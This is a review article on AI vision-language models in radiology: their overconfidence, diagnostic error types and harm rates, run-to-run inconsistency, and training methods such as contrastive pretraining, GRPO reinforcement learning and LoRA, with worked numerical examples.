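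People are overconfident too. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, describes an Israeli study in which professionals were very confident but diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays correctly. It is therefore fair to compare a model with the doctor who would otherwise read the scan. On RadLE 2.0, the radiologists still managed their confidence better than any model.

Training can improve calibration. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) presents ConRad, which fine-tunes a medical model to state its confidence alongside each report, so that radiologists can check the doubtful reports more closely. It improved calibration substantially. In *Just how sure are you?*, the model trained for calibration gave fewer wrong recommendations per 100 patients because it abstained when unsure, while the comparison methods kept making recommendations however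 hard the questions were. That test used multiple-choice questions, for which calibration is easier than for a free-text report with a dozen separate claims. The problem is still far from solved in radiology generally, and Microsoft Research's *Introducing CARE-X* puts the lack of calibrated confidence first among the gaps in current models.

### How models misread images

Confidence matters less if the mistakes are easy to spot. Datta and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote out on the first version of the examination and sorted the errors by type. These examples all come from GPT-5:

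| Error | What the image showed | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | The lower end of the left ureter bulging into the bladder | Did not report the bulge |
| Invented finding | Normal kidneys, in the same image | Reported many cysts and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Wrong location | A parasitic cyst in the right atrium of the heart | Saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the atrium |
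| Wrong interpretation | A dislocation between the collarbone and the shoulder blade | Saw the raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
| Stopping too early | The brain malformation Joubert syndrome | Settled on a different disease because one part of the brainstem looked abnormal |
| Summary contradicts findings | An abnormal chest X-ray | Described over-inflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |

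A doctor who reads GPT-5's description of over-inflated lungs will notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The missed bulge, like any omission, creates no such inconsistency for the doctor to notice. Datta and colleagues consider errors of perception common, especially missed findings, but they give no counts.

Some of the reported error patterns resemble human biases. GPT-5 tended to diagnose rare abnormalities of the lung's blood vessels as common acute conditions such as pneumonia. For a child with an underdeveloped thigh bone, its reasoning started with displaced hips, briefly mentioned the signs of the real condition, and then returned to displaced hips.

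In one error, GPT-5 identified both abnormal connections between the bones of a foot but named only one in its answer, probably because the examiners' instructions required a single diagnosis. The whole classification also depends on written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect how a model reached its answer. If the text doesn't mention a finding, the model may have missed it or may have detected it without mentioning it.

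### Which wrong answers could harm a patient

Mistaking one harmless cyst for another may change nothing, but missing a ruptured aneurysm can kill. Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in harm in *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*. They chose 100 brain and spine cases from Radiopaedia, a public teaching collection, to approximate the mix in routine practice, and rated 65 as straightforward. Five neuroradiologists and five models received one to four images and a short history for each case. The models ran in January and February 2025.

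Two raters called a diagnosis harmful if it met any of three conditions:

- It missed a critical, time-sensitive condition, such as a stroke, and so would delay treatment.
- It labelled a benign lesion malignant or a malignant one benign.
- It could lead to an unnecessary invasive procedure, or treated normal anatomy as disease.

| | Neuro-radiologists | Gemini 2.0 | OpenAI o1 | Llama 3.2 90B | Qwen 2.5 | Grok-2 |
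|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 86% | 35% | 27% | 24% | 23% | 9% |
| **Harmful diagnosis** | **15%** | **28%** | **37%** | **30%** | **32%** | **45%** |
| Delayed treatment | 2% | 16% | 16% | 14% | 17% | 28% |
| Benign/malignant mix-up | 11% | 11% | 21% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Overdiagnosis | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overlooked an abnormality | not rated | 27% | 25% | 31% | 33% | 41% |
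| Invented a finding | not rated | 17% | 19% | 26% | 23% | 42% |

If every harmful diagnosis was also wrong, 39% to 51% of wrong answers were potentially harmful, depending on the model. Accuracy is only a rough guide to this risk. OpenAI o1 was right slightly more often than Llama but gave 37 harmful diagnoses to Llama's 30, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Gemini confused benign and malignant lesions no more often than the neuroradiologists did. Nearly all its extra harm came from missed emergencies, with 16 cases compared with an average of two for the neuroradiologists. A department trying such a model would do well not to use it for patients who might have a stroke or a bleed, even if its average accuracy looked tolerable.

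The comparison with the neuroradiologists is approximate. Raters judged 15% of the neuroradiologists' diagnoses harmful but only 14% wrong, so the two ratings are slightly inconsistent. The raters also knew which answers came from people. The models were given preselected images that clearly showed the disease, so their harm rates might be higher on whole scans. These models are nearly two years old, but the three definitions would apply equally well to newer ones, and few studies report anything comparable.

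Most of the models mistook susceptibility-weighted MRI, a type of image that makes traces of old bleeding stand out, for a more ordinary type, so they consistently misdiagnosed conditions that show up mainly on those images. Models also confused left with right, and often placed abnormalities from other lobes of the brain in the temporal lobe.

### Missing the second fracture

Newer models still make serious mistakes. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven consumer systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic. Thirty of the cases included X-rays, CT or MRI. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed every grade. A free-text answer passed if acting on it as written would have been acceptable care. A multiple-choice answer had to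 have the right option and a sound reading of the case.

Only 47 of the 224 answers (21%) passed. The best systems passed eight cases and the worst five, a difference that chance could explain. The study does not rate harm separately, but by its test, most of the free-text answers that failed would have led to unacceptable care.

These percentages say nothing about ordinary patients, because each case had to contain a feature that the clinicians expected to trip a model up. No doctors took the same test, so it is also unclear how many cases a typical surgeon would have passed. (The researchers may sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept private, which gives them an interest in the test's reputation.)

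Sharma and colleagues conclude that models stop searching an image after the first finding. On an X-ray of a broken thigh bone and a broken kneecap, only two systems reported both. On a hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. But that fracture was hidden, so the models may have missed it because they couldn't detect it, not because they had stopped searching. Either failure could leave a fracture untreated, but asking directly about the kneecap, or covering the broken thigh bone, would help to tell them apart.

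The researchers propose measuring the share of expert-identified findings that a model reports. This would reveal any additional findings a model misses, which tests like Radiology's Last Exam can't detect because they ask for one diagnosis per image.

Wrong answers also tended towards overtreatment. Six of the seven systems chose the same operation for a patient who needed none. A 73-year-old woman with an artificial knee had pain and swelling after a fall. Most systems diagnosed a fracture beside the implant, some in the thigh bone and some in the shin bone. Two recommended replacing the implant, which the graders judged unnecessary.

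No system expressed doubt, asked for better images or declined to answer on any case it got wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better explanations from a language model led readers to reject fewer of its correct suggestions but also to accept more of its wrong ones.

### The same scan, a different answer

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so a user who uploads the same scan twice may get two different diagnoses. Datta and colleagues compared the marks from each model's three runs using weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. GPT-5 averaged 0.64, o3 0.61, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.53 and Grok-4 0.41.

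If two runs each got 15 of the 50 cases right, ignoring half marks, a value of 0.64 would mean that they agreed on about 42 cases. The second run would fail about a quarter of the cases that the first got right.

Kappa compares the marks given to answers, not the answers themselves, so a model that diagnoses a tumour in one run and an infection in the next, from the same scan, counts as consistent if both answers are wrong. Kappa can also mislead when a model is very weak. Claude Opus 4.1 had a kappa of about zero, which Datta and colleagues interpret as poor reproducibility, but it scored 1% overall, so its runs must have agreed on nearly every case by scoring zero.

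Similar total scores do not guarantee stable answers either. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* calls the model's performance stable because its three runs had similar scores, but those scores could have come from partly different cases.

ClinEdge included six cases in both multiple-choice and free-text form. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed one form and failed the other. Sharma and colleagues attribute these reversals to the format, but each system answered each form only once. They also found that some systems answered an identical question differently on different dates, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

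The newest models still have this problem on questions far easier than radiology. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple everyday questions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

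If a model's answer changes when it is asked the same question several times, that is a good reason to refer the case to a radiologist, but an unchanged answer is much less reassuring. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, which tested 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. The questions were text-only, so the results may not carry over fully to images. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

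The models got 73.5% of the questions right on average and chose a high-risk wrong option on 12.0%, so nearly half of their errors were high-risk. Confidence here means how consistently a model chose the same option, usually over 20 attempts. Confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. About two-thirds of the high-risk errors, or 8.0% of all answers, had a confidence of at least 80%.

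Taking the majority answer from repeated attempts changed the average results by less than a point. Combining three models didn't help either, partly because all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. Most systems also picked the same wrong option on nine of ClinEdge's 11 multiple-choice cases. A patient who checks ChatGPT's reading with Gemini may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

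Letting models consult Radiopaedia articles reduced high-risk errors to 9.6%. A multi-step search raised accuracy further, to 78.1%, but left confident high-risk errors at 8.0%, the same rate as without articles.

The dangerous errors clustered in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option. If errors on scans cluster similarly, a hospital could identify the types of case that models repeatedly get dangerously wrong and send every such case to a radiologist, however confident the model is.

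## How a model is trained for radiology

Developers can try to reduce errors like these by training a model further on radiology data. They usually train in stages, because each kind of training improves a different part of the model. Mall and colleagues first trained Harrison.Rad 1.5's language model on the text of reports, then its vision encoder on images paired with reports, and finally the two together on questions and answers. They say that working on one goal at a time makes training more stable and helps the model learn more from each example. Other developers add reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones.

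### Learning the language of reports

The first stage uses the same method that built the language model in the first place. The model predicts each next token of a report, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss,

L = −Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over every token in the report. A token to which the model gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the loss, and one to which it gave 5% adds 3.0.

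This stage takes fairly few resources because it needs no images. It teaches the model radiologists' vocabulary and which findings tend to occur together. But the model also learns the repetitive phrasing of reports. In chest X-ray reports, the words "no pleural effusion or" very often precede "pneumothorax", so a model can reduce its loss by memorising the phrase, whatever the patient's lungs look like. After this stage, the model can write a convincing report of a normal chest without an image.

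For MedGemma 1.5, Google added images to the same training task. It froze the vision encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and trained the language model to predict the text paired with each image. This training links words to image tokens, but it can't recover a detail that the frozen encoder fails to capture.

### Matching scans with reports

Traditionally, training a vision encoder requires radiologists to label thousands of scans for one disease. Alibaba's DAMO Academy estimates that this usually takes two years per disease, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). Contrastive training avoids this labelling by using reports that hospitals already have and teaching the encoder to match each report to its scan.

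It works on a batch of N scans and their N reports. The vision encoder turns each scan into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each report. The similarity s(i, k) between scan i and report k is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. A softmax converts the similarities into the probability that scan i belongs to report k:

p(i, k) = exp(s(i, k)/τ) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m)/τ)

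The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. If q(i, i) is the same probability calculated in the other direction, from report i to its own scan, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log p(i, i) + log q(i, i)].

This example uses three chest X-rays and τ = 0.1. Each cell shows the similarity, followed by the probability that the scan in that row belongs to the report in that column.

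| | Report A: right pneumothorax | Report B: left pneumothorax | Report C: enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.5 (72%) | 0.4 (27%) | 0.1 (1%) |
| Scan B | 0.3 (11%) | 0.5 (84%) | 0.2 (4%) |
| Scan C | 0.1 (1%) | 0.2 (2%) | 0.6 (98%) |

The losses for the three scans are 0.33 (−log 0.72), 0.17 and 0.02, which average 0.17. The losses for the reports have the same average, so the loss for the batch is also 0.17. Guessing would give a loss of log 3, or 1.10. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from confusing the two pneumothoraces, so the next adjustment to the weights will mostly teach the model to tell those two patients apart. To do that, the encoder has to represent which side the air is on.

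If report B had described a broken collarbone instead, with a similarity of 0.1 to scan A, the encoder would already match scan A to its own report with a probability of 96%. The loss for scan A would be 0.04 instead of 0.33, and the encoder would learn very little from the comparison. A random batch contains many comparisons this easy, and an encoder can get most of them right by recognising only the body part.

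Harrison.ai therefore constructs hard negatives, which are wrong descriptions that read almost like the right one but differ clinically. For a scan with a small effusion on the left, one could replace "left" with "right". Mall and colleagues vary the descriptions in many clinically important ways, starting with easy contrasts and introducing harder ones as the encoder improves. However, each altered description must be false. If the patient has effusions on both sides, the encoder learns to reject a correct statement.

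An encoder trained this way can look for a disease that nobody labelled. Kenia, McNamara and Lotter (2026), in *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models*, compare a scan's vector with the vectors of phrases describing a disease and of phrases describing normal anatomy. The difference between the two similarities is a score on which a hospital can set a threshold. But the encoder can't write text until a developer connects it to a language model. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, connected a language model to the vision encoder of CT-CLIP, a contrastive model for chest CT, and trained the result, CT-CHAT, on more than 2.7 million questions and answers.

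### Learning to answer questions

In this stage, called instruction tuning, the model again learns to predict tokens, but the text is now the answer to a question about an image. Harrison.ai derived its questions from real cases, covering tasks such as giving an overall assessment, locating a finding and comparing the image with an earlier study. Many developers also train their models to write captions for images, but Harrison.ai dropped captioning after finding that it made no difference to later performance.

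Stanford researchers built CheXOne, a chest X-ray model, by training a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 14.7 million examples covering 36 tasks (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*). About 4.5 million of the examples include written reasoning that leads to the answer.

A text-only language model wrote the reasoning that CheXOne learned to imitate. The researchers gave the text-only model the radiologist's report, a question and the correct answer, and instructed it to explain the answer as if it were looking at the X-ray. This costs little, but the explanations are reconstructed from the report and the answer, not based on the image. In one sample, the reasoning describes the heart as "unchanged", which nobody could know from a single X-ray.

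The alternative is to record how radiologists reason. *CheXthought* (2026) presents 103,592 reasoning traces from 501 radiologists in 71 countries, and records where on the image they directed their attention. Models trained on these data classified disease more accurately and communicated uncertainty better. But even with this many radiologists, the dataset covers only about 50,000 X-rays, so most developers will probably still need machine-written reasoning to build larger datasets.

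Google also trained MedGemma 1.5 on the outputs of other models, a technique called distillation. It first trained separate teacher models on CT, MRI and microscope slides. MedGemma then learned to reproduce the probabilities that the teachers assigned to possible next tokens. These probabilities contain more information than a single correct token because they also show which alternatives were plausible according to the teacher, but they include the teachers' mistakes as well.

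### Rewards for checkable answers

A weakness of token-by-token training in medicine is that it penalises a correct report in unusual words more than a report that says "left" instead of "right", which has only one wrong word. Reinforcement learning is based on the finished answer instead. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) recommends it for medicine, where detailed annotations are scarce and expensive, because it requires only the right answer and not an expert's reasoning.

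CheXOne's second stage used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes eight answers, with some randomness so that they differ. A program gives each answer a reward r, made up of one point for the required format and up to one more for the content:

- For a multiple-choice question, the content point depends on choosing the right option.
- When the model has to draw a box around a finding, it earns the area where its box overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover.
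- For a report, the reward comes from RadCliQ, an automatic measure of errors that tracks radiologists' preferences fairly well.

The program then compares each answer with the other seven by calculating its advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If all eight answers have the right format and six give the right option, those six score 2 points and the other two score 1. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. On a harder question with only two right answers out of eight, each right answer would have an advantage of +1.73, so it would affect the model more.

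To keep the model from changing too fast, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL.

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. CheXOne used ε = 0.2, so once a good answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no extra gain in that update. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted, and β sets the penalty for that drift.

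When all eight answers to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the model on each question eight times in advance and kept the 20% of questions on which the rewards varied most. That cut the computing time for this stage from an estimated 6,500 hours on H100 chips to about 1,300, and training on these questions worked much better than training on a random selection of the same size.

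Reinforcement learning raised CheXOne's accuracy on ReXVQA from 89.2% to 96.2%. Most of the gain remained when the model answered without writing out its reasoning (94.7%), so better explanations can't account for all of it. The gain also doesn't prove that the model reads X-rays better, because the reward for choosing the right option is the same whether the model found the answer in the image or guessed it from the wording. CheXOne's training data included ReXVQA's training questions, and Asadi and colleagues' text-only model beat radiologists on this benchmark after learning from the same kind of questions.

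Developers can discourage guessing by rewarding a task that requires the image. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for locating anatomical regions as it goes through the X-ray, as well as for writing the report. *CARE-X* (2026) instead strengthens the model before reinforcement learning by training it together with extra output layers for tasks such as detection.

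### Full training and LoRA

CheXOne's developers updated every weight in the model during the first stage, and all but the vision encoder's weights during the second. The two stages took about 11 days on eight H100 chips. Many hospitals and small research groups can't afford that much computing, or don't have the millions of examples that would justify it.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is much cheaper. It leaves each large matrix of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

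W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it contains about 6.55 million weights. With a rank r of 16, B is 2,560 × 16 and A is 16 × 2,560, so training adjusts only 81,920 numbers, 1.25% as many as W contains. The constant α scales the change to W.

In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) used LoRA with this rank to fine-tune MedGemma 4B on a single A100 chip. They trained it on 2,000 X-rays with written reasoning, then used 1,000 more for reinforcement learning. Another advantage of LoRA is that it leaves the original weights unchanged, so a hospital can restore the original model by removing the added weights.

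Like many developers, Berger and colleagues applied LoRA only to the language model and froze the vision encoder. A model trained this way can learn to use the encoder's vectors better, but it can't learn to report hairline fractures that those vectors don't record. A developer can check for this problem with little computation by training a simple classifier on the frozen encoder's output. If the classifier can't detect the fractures either, the encoder probably needs training.

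### From slices to volumes

For CT and MRI, developers also have to choose between a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional encoder. MedGemma 1.5 encodes scans slice by slice, which lets Google reuse an encoder trained on many kinds of images. But the encoder processes each slice separately, so the language model has to combine information across slices. For the first MedGemma, Google chose CT and MRI slices that a radiologist's report had linked to an abnormality (*MedGemma Technical Report*). This is an efficient way to collect examples of disease, but it does not train a model to find the relevant slice in a whole scan.

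A three-dimensional encoder processes neighbouring slices together. This helps distinguish a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice, from a nodule, which soon ends. Kenia and colleagues report that the encoder in Merlin, Stanford's model for abdominal CT, reduces a block of 224 × 224 × 160 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) to 490 vectors, while CT-CLIP's reduces 480 × 480 × 240 voxels to 13,824. Both models then pool these vectors into a single vector for the whole scan, which contrastive training compares with the whole report.

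A single vector is a poor summary of an abdominal scan because it can leave out small abnormalities. *Boosting Vision Semantic Density with Anatomy Normality Modeling for Medical Vision-language Pre-training* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bladder stone that occupied less than a thousandth of the scan. The stone was mentioned in the radiology report, but an encoder trained on whole scans didn't focus on it.

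Shui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Vision-Language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding*, dealt with this by matching each organ to its own part of the report. Their model, fVLM, learns in four steps:

1. A program called TotalSegmentator outlines 104 structures in the CT, and the researchers merge them into 36 groups. They merge the five lobes of the lungs, for example, because a report may mention "lung inflammation" without naming a lobe.
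2. A language model divides the report into a description of each organ. An organ that the report doesn't mention gets a standard sentence saying that it has no significant abnormalities.
3. The vision encoder combines the vectors from inside each organ's outline into one vector for that organ.
4. The contrastive loss compares livers only with descriptions of livers, pancreases only with descriptions of pancreases, and so on, and adds up the results.

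RADAR, which DAMO Academy and a hospital of Zhejiang University published in *Science* in September 2026, applies the same idea on a larger scale, first finding the organs and then linking each one to its description. On their page for RADAR, the developers report more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations and 15 million organ-level pairs. There are about 37 pairs per examination, close to one for each of the 36 structures, so a large share of the pairs probably describe healthy organs.

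Separating the organs also loses information, because radiologists judge whether a spleen is enlarged partly from its surroundings and the patient's build. Kenia and colleagues restore this context by adding a small network in which the organs' vectors influence one another. They also match the whole scan to the whole report. Because they keep Merlin or CT-CLIP frozen, training takes less than an hour once they have stored the frozen model's outputs.

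### Two healthy livers

Matching organ by organ makes false negatives, an old problem in contrastive training, much worse. A false negative here is a correct match that is labelled wrong in training, not a missed disease. The ordinary loss treats every report except the patient's own as wrong. This is nearly always reasonable for whole scans, since only 0.2% of the patients in Shui and colleagues' data had nothing abnormal anywhere. But most patients have a healthy liver. If patients A and B both do, the description of B's liver is also true of A's, yet the loss counts it as a mismatch.

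Suppose patient C has a liver tumour, and the model already understands the three livers well. For A's scan, it divides its probability almost equally between the two healthy descriptions. Training changes each similarity in proportion to the target minus the model's probability:

| For the scan of A's healthy liver | Description A (healthy) | Description B (healthy) | Description C (tumour) |
|---|---|---|---|
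| Model's probability | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Ordinary target | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Resulting push | +52 | −48 | −4 |
| fVLM's corrected target | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Resulting push | +2 | +2 | −4 |

The ordinary target trains the encoder mainly to separate two healthy livers, which it can do only by learning irrelevant details of the patients or of the radiologists' wording. Training with the corrected target most strongly separates healthy livers from one with a tumour.

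To make this correction, Shui and colleagues need to know which organs are healthy. They treat an organ as normal if the radiologist didn't mention it in the impression, the short summary at the end of a report. Two normal organs of the same kind then count as a match. The rule is easy to apply but can miss findings, because a radiologist may describe a harmless cyst in the body of the report and leave it out of the impression. Kenia and colleagues use a language model to classify each organ as normal or abnormal from the report.

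Diseased organs can be false negatives too, for instance when two patients both have acute pancreatitis. No simple rule identifies these pairs, so Shui and colleagues train two models alternately, and each helps to set the other's targets:

new target = 0.5 × old target + 0.5 × the other model's probability

If the other model gives 45% to each of the two pancreatitis descriptions and 10% to a third, the target for the patient's own description falls from 100% to 72.5%, and the other pancreatitis description gets 22.5% instead of zero. Using a second model roughly doubles the amount of training, and the method fails when both models make the same mistake.

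On the validation patients, matching by organ raised the average AUC from 0.709 to 0.760. Correcting the healthy pairs then raised it to 0.787, a gain about half as large, and adding the second model raised it to 0.798. Cao and colleagues later trained a network to reconstruct healthy organs. It reconstructs diseased organs badly, so the difference between the original and the reconstruction helps the encoder detect abnormalities.

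### Where the training data come from

Developers count their training data in different units, so the largest number in an announcement may be a poor indication of how many patients the data came from.

| Model or dataset | Scans | Source and accompanying text |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | About 6.5 million X-ray and mammography studies | Clinical cases, turned into about 18 million conversations |
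| RADAR | Over 400,000 abdominal CT examinations | Clinical reports, divided into 15 million organ-level pairs |
| fVLM | 272,124 CT scans of 69,086 patients | Clinical reports, divided by organ |
| Merlin's dataset | 25,494 abdominal CT scans of 18,317 patients | Reports from Stanford |
| CT-RATE | 25,692 chest CT scans of 21,304 patients | Reports and labels for 18 abnormalities |
| MedGemma 1.5 (additions) | 605,732 chest X-ray, 282,963 CT and 167,674 MRI examples | Reports from an Indian hospital system (X-rays) and US outpatient centres (CT and MRI) |

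Harrison.ai made nearly three conversations from each study, which added training examples but no new patients. Similarly, CT-RATE has 50,188 volumes from only 25,692 scans because its developers reconstructed many of the scans in more than one way. Merlin's developers added another kind of information by training on more than 15,000 scans with both reports and diagnosis codes from the patients' records, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*).

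The training method matters as well as the amount of data. When Shui and colleagues trained an ordinary contrastive model on the same patients as fVLM, its average AUC on the test patients was 0.684, compared with 0.813 for fVLM. fVLM also scored higher when both models were trained on less data.

Rare diseases remain scarce even in the largest collections. A condition that affects one patient in 10,000 would appear about 40 times in RADAR's examinations and two or three times in CT-RATE. Harrison.ai shows its model examples of under-represented diseases more often than the diseases occur, and Berger and colleagues chose their X-rays so that at least 5% showed each finding. Repetition keeps a model from ignoring a rare disease, but 40 patients can't show all the forms it takes. Repetition may also teach the model to expect the disease too often, so the developer has to check for false alarms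 on a realistic mix of patients.

### What reports leave out, and what they add

Radiologists write reports for other doctors and don't list everything a scan shows. A radiologist looking for a blood clot may not mention an old, harmless cyst. fVLM's standard sentence then labels the organ as normal, and a model trained to write reports learns to leave such findings out. That may be acceptable for a harmless cyst, but the same thing happens when the radiologist missed a tumour. More reports from the same radiologists won't fix this, so training needs a second reading of the scan or a later diagnosis from the patient's record.

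Reports also contain information that isn't in the image, such as comparisons with earlier scans ("unchanged nodule"). A model that gets only the current scan can't determine whether anything has changed, but the training loss still rewards it for guessing. CheXOne still did this after training. In a study where senior radiologists edited its drafts, it compared X-rays with earlier ones that it hadn't received. Zhang and colleagues call this a stylistic artefact, but it could be more serious, because a radiologist who reads that a nodule is unchanged may decide that it needs no follow-up.

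Google removed mentions of change over time from chest X-ray reports during MedGemma 1.5's pretraining (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*). This stops the model from learning to invent comparisons with earlier X-rays, but it also removes the examples it could learn real comparisons from. Google therefore added sequences of X-rays from the same patients later, during reinforcement learning. CheXOne was also trained on tasks with both the current and the earlier X-ray, but its drafts still contained invented comparisons, so adding such examples isn't enough by itself.

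### One hospital's habits

A model can learn patterns specific to one hospital's patients, scanners and labels, and then do worse at other hospitals. When Shui and colleagues trained fVLM on CT-RATE, its AUC was 0.778 on other patients from that dataset and 0.680 on Rad-ChestCT, an external dataset.

Berger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. They trained MedGemma 4B on MIMIC-CXR, a set of X-rays from a single institution, using labels that follow the CheXpert scheme. They then tested it on X-rays from Stanford, labelled under the same scheme, and from the US National Institutes of Health, labelled under a different one. The table gives the macro-F1, which counts rare and common findings equally. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases and most of the findings it reports are correct.

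| | Stanford, same labelling scheme | NIH, different scheme |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B before fine-tuning | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| After training on written reasoning | 0.282 | 0.299 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.346 | 0.243 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score on the Stanford X-rays, which were labelled under the scheme used in training, but cancelled the earlier gain on the other test set, which was labelled differently. Both sets came from hospitals that had supplied no training data, so the model had apparently adapted more to the labelling scheme than to one hospital's machines. A developer who tested only on the Stanford X-rays would have concluded that reinforcement learning helped.

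Berger and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning itself is at fault, at least for small models and standard benchmarks, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Each test had only about 500 X-rays, and all the rewards came from one institution's images and one set of labels. They also cite Nvidia's NV-Reason, which scored 0.755 on the Stanford X-rays and 0.297 on the NIH ones. But those averages cover different findings, and there is no score from before reinforcement learning to compare them with. Training on many sources, as CheXOne's developers did with 30 public datasets, is a reasonable precaution, though it works only if the labels differ in style.

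Reinforcement learning can also fail more visibly. In early runs, Berger and colleagues' model began to repeat itself and its scores fell quickly. They stopped both problems by limiting the size of each update and penalising drift from the earlier model. One of their reward programs also deducted points when a single label dominated the model's recent answers.

### Losing old skills

Training on new material can overwrite what a model learned earlier. MedGemma 1.5 classifies MRI volumes much better than its predecessor (64.7% against 51.3%), but its score on SlakeVQA, a set of questions about medical images, fell from 72.3 to 59.8. On PubMedQA, which tests understanding of medical research, it fell from 73.4% to 67.6%. Google also changed its prompts between the two versions, and the SlakeVQA score depends on matching the wording of the expected answer, so overwriting may not explain the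 whole decline.

The usual way to protect a model's existing skills during fine-tuning is replay, which means mixing some of the original training data in with the new. Google did this for both versions of MedGemma, but some of the second version's scores still fell. Replay also uses computing time that could have gone into radiology. Harrison.ai instead kept its training mostly to radiology, reasoning that the model's limited capacity should go into reading and reporting images. This is sensible for a product that only drafts X-ray reports, but a hospital that also wants the model to summarise patients' records or answer questions about drugs would have to test those skills again after every round of fine-tuning.

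## How much of the gap specialised training has closed

The clearest way to measure the effect of fine-tuning is to give the same model the same test before and after. Few studies do this. Most compare a specialised model with a general-purpose one that also differs in size, age and settings, so a difference in scores can have several causes.

### The same model before and after fine-tuning

Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2025), in *RadImageNet-VQA*, tested three open-weight models (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Lingshu-7B) on CT and MRI before and after fine-tuning. They used templates to turn experts' labels for body part and disease into 6.75 million questions and answers about 750,000 single images, and fine-tuned the models on these and some smaller datasets. On 1,000 images held back from training, average accuracy rose by 19.5 to 22.5 percentage points.

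| Question | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Which body part is this? (multiple choice) | 81–89% | 98.5–99.4% |
| Is anything abnormal? (yes or no) | 48–70% | 86–88% |

Recognising a shoulder has little clinical value, because the radiologist already knows which body part the scan shows. Detecting abnormalities is more useful, but some of that gain may come from the mix of images in the test. About 72% of the images were abnormal, so a program that always answered "abnormal" would have scored higher than all three models did before fine-tuning. Lingshu-7B's score rose from 48% to 88% after fine-tuning. Learning that most of the images are abnormal could account for 24 of those 40 points, so only the other 16 are good evidence that the model got better at recognising disease.

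Naming the disease in free text is closer to a radiologist's job. Before fine-tuning, the three models named it correctly in 10% to 16% of images, compared with 16% for GPT-5, 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for MedGemma 4B, the best of the 12 models in the study. Fine-tuning helped with some conditions, such as cartilage damage and liver lesions, but naming diseases remained the weakest task. The fine-tuned models still performed poorly on rare or subtle injuries such as torn knee ligaments.

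The study also compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Lingshu-7B, which has the same architecture but whose training included medical data. This gives a rough idea of what broad medical training adds. Before fine-tuning on radiology, Lingshu averaged 60% to Qwen's 56%. It was better at naming diseases but much worse at detecting abnormalities (48% against 70%). After fine-tuning, the two performed almost identically, so the radiology data made far more difference than the earlier medical training.

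Butsanets and colleagues conclude that broad general training gives a model a better foundation than existing medical training, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They list MedGemma 4B's average score as 51.5%, whereas its nine scores in the same table average 62.3%, close to the best general-purpose model's 63.6%.

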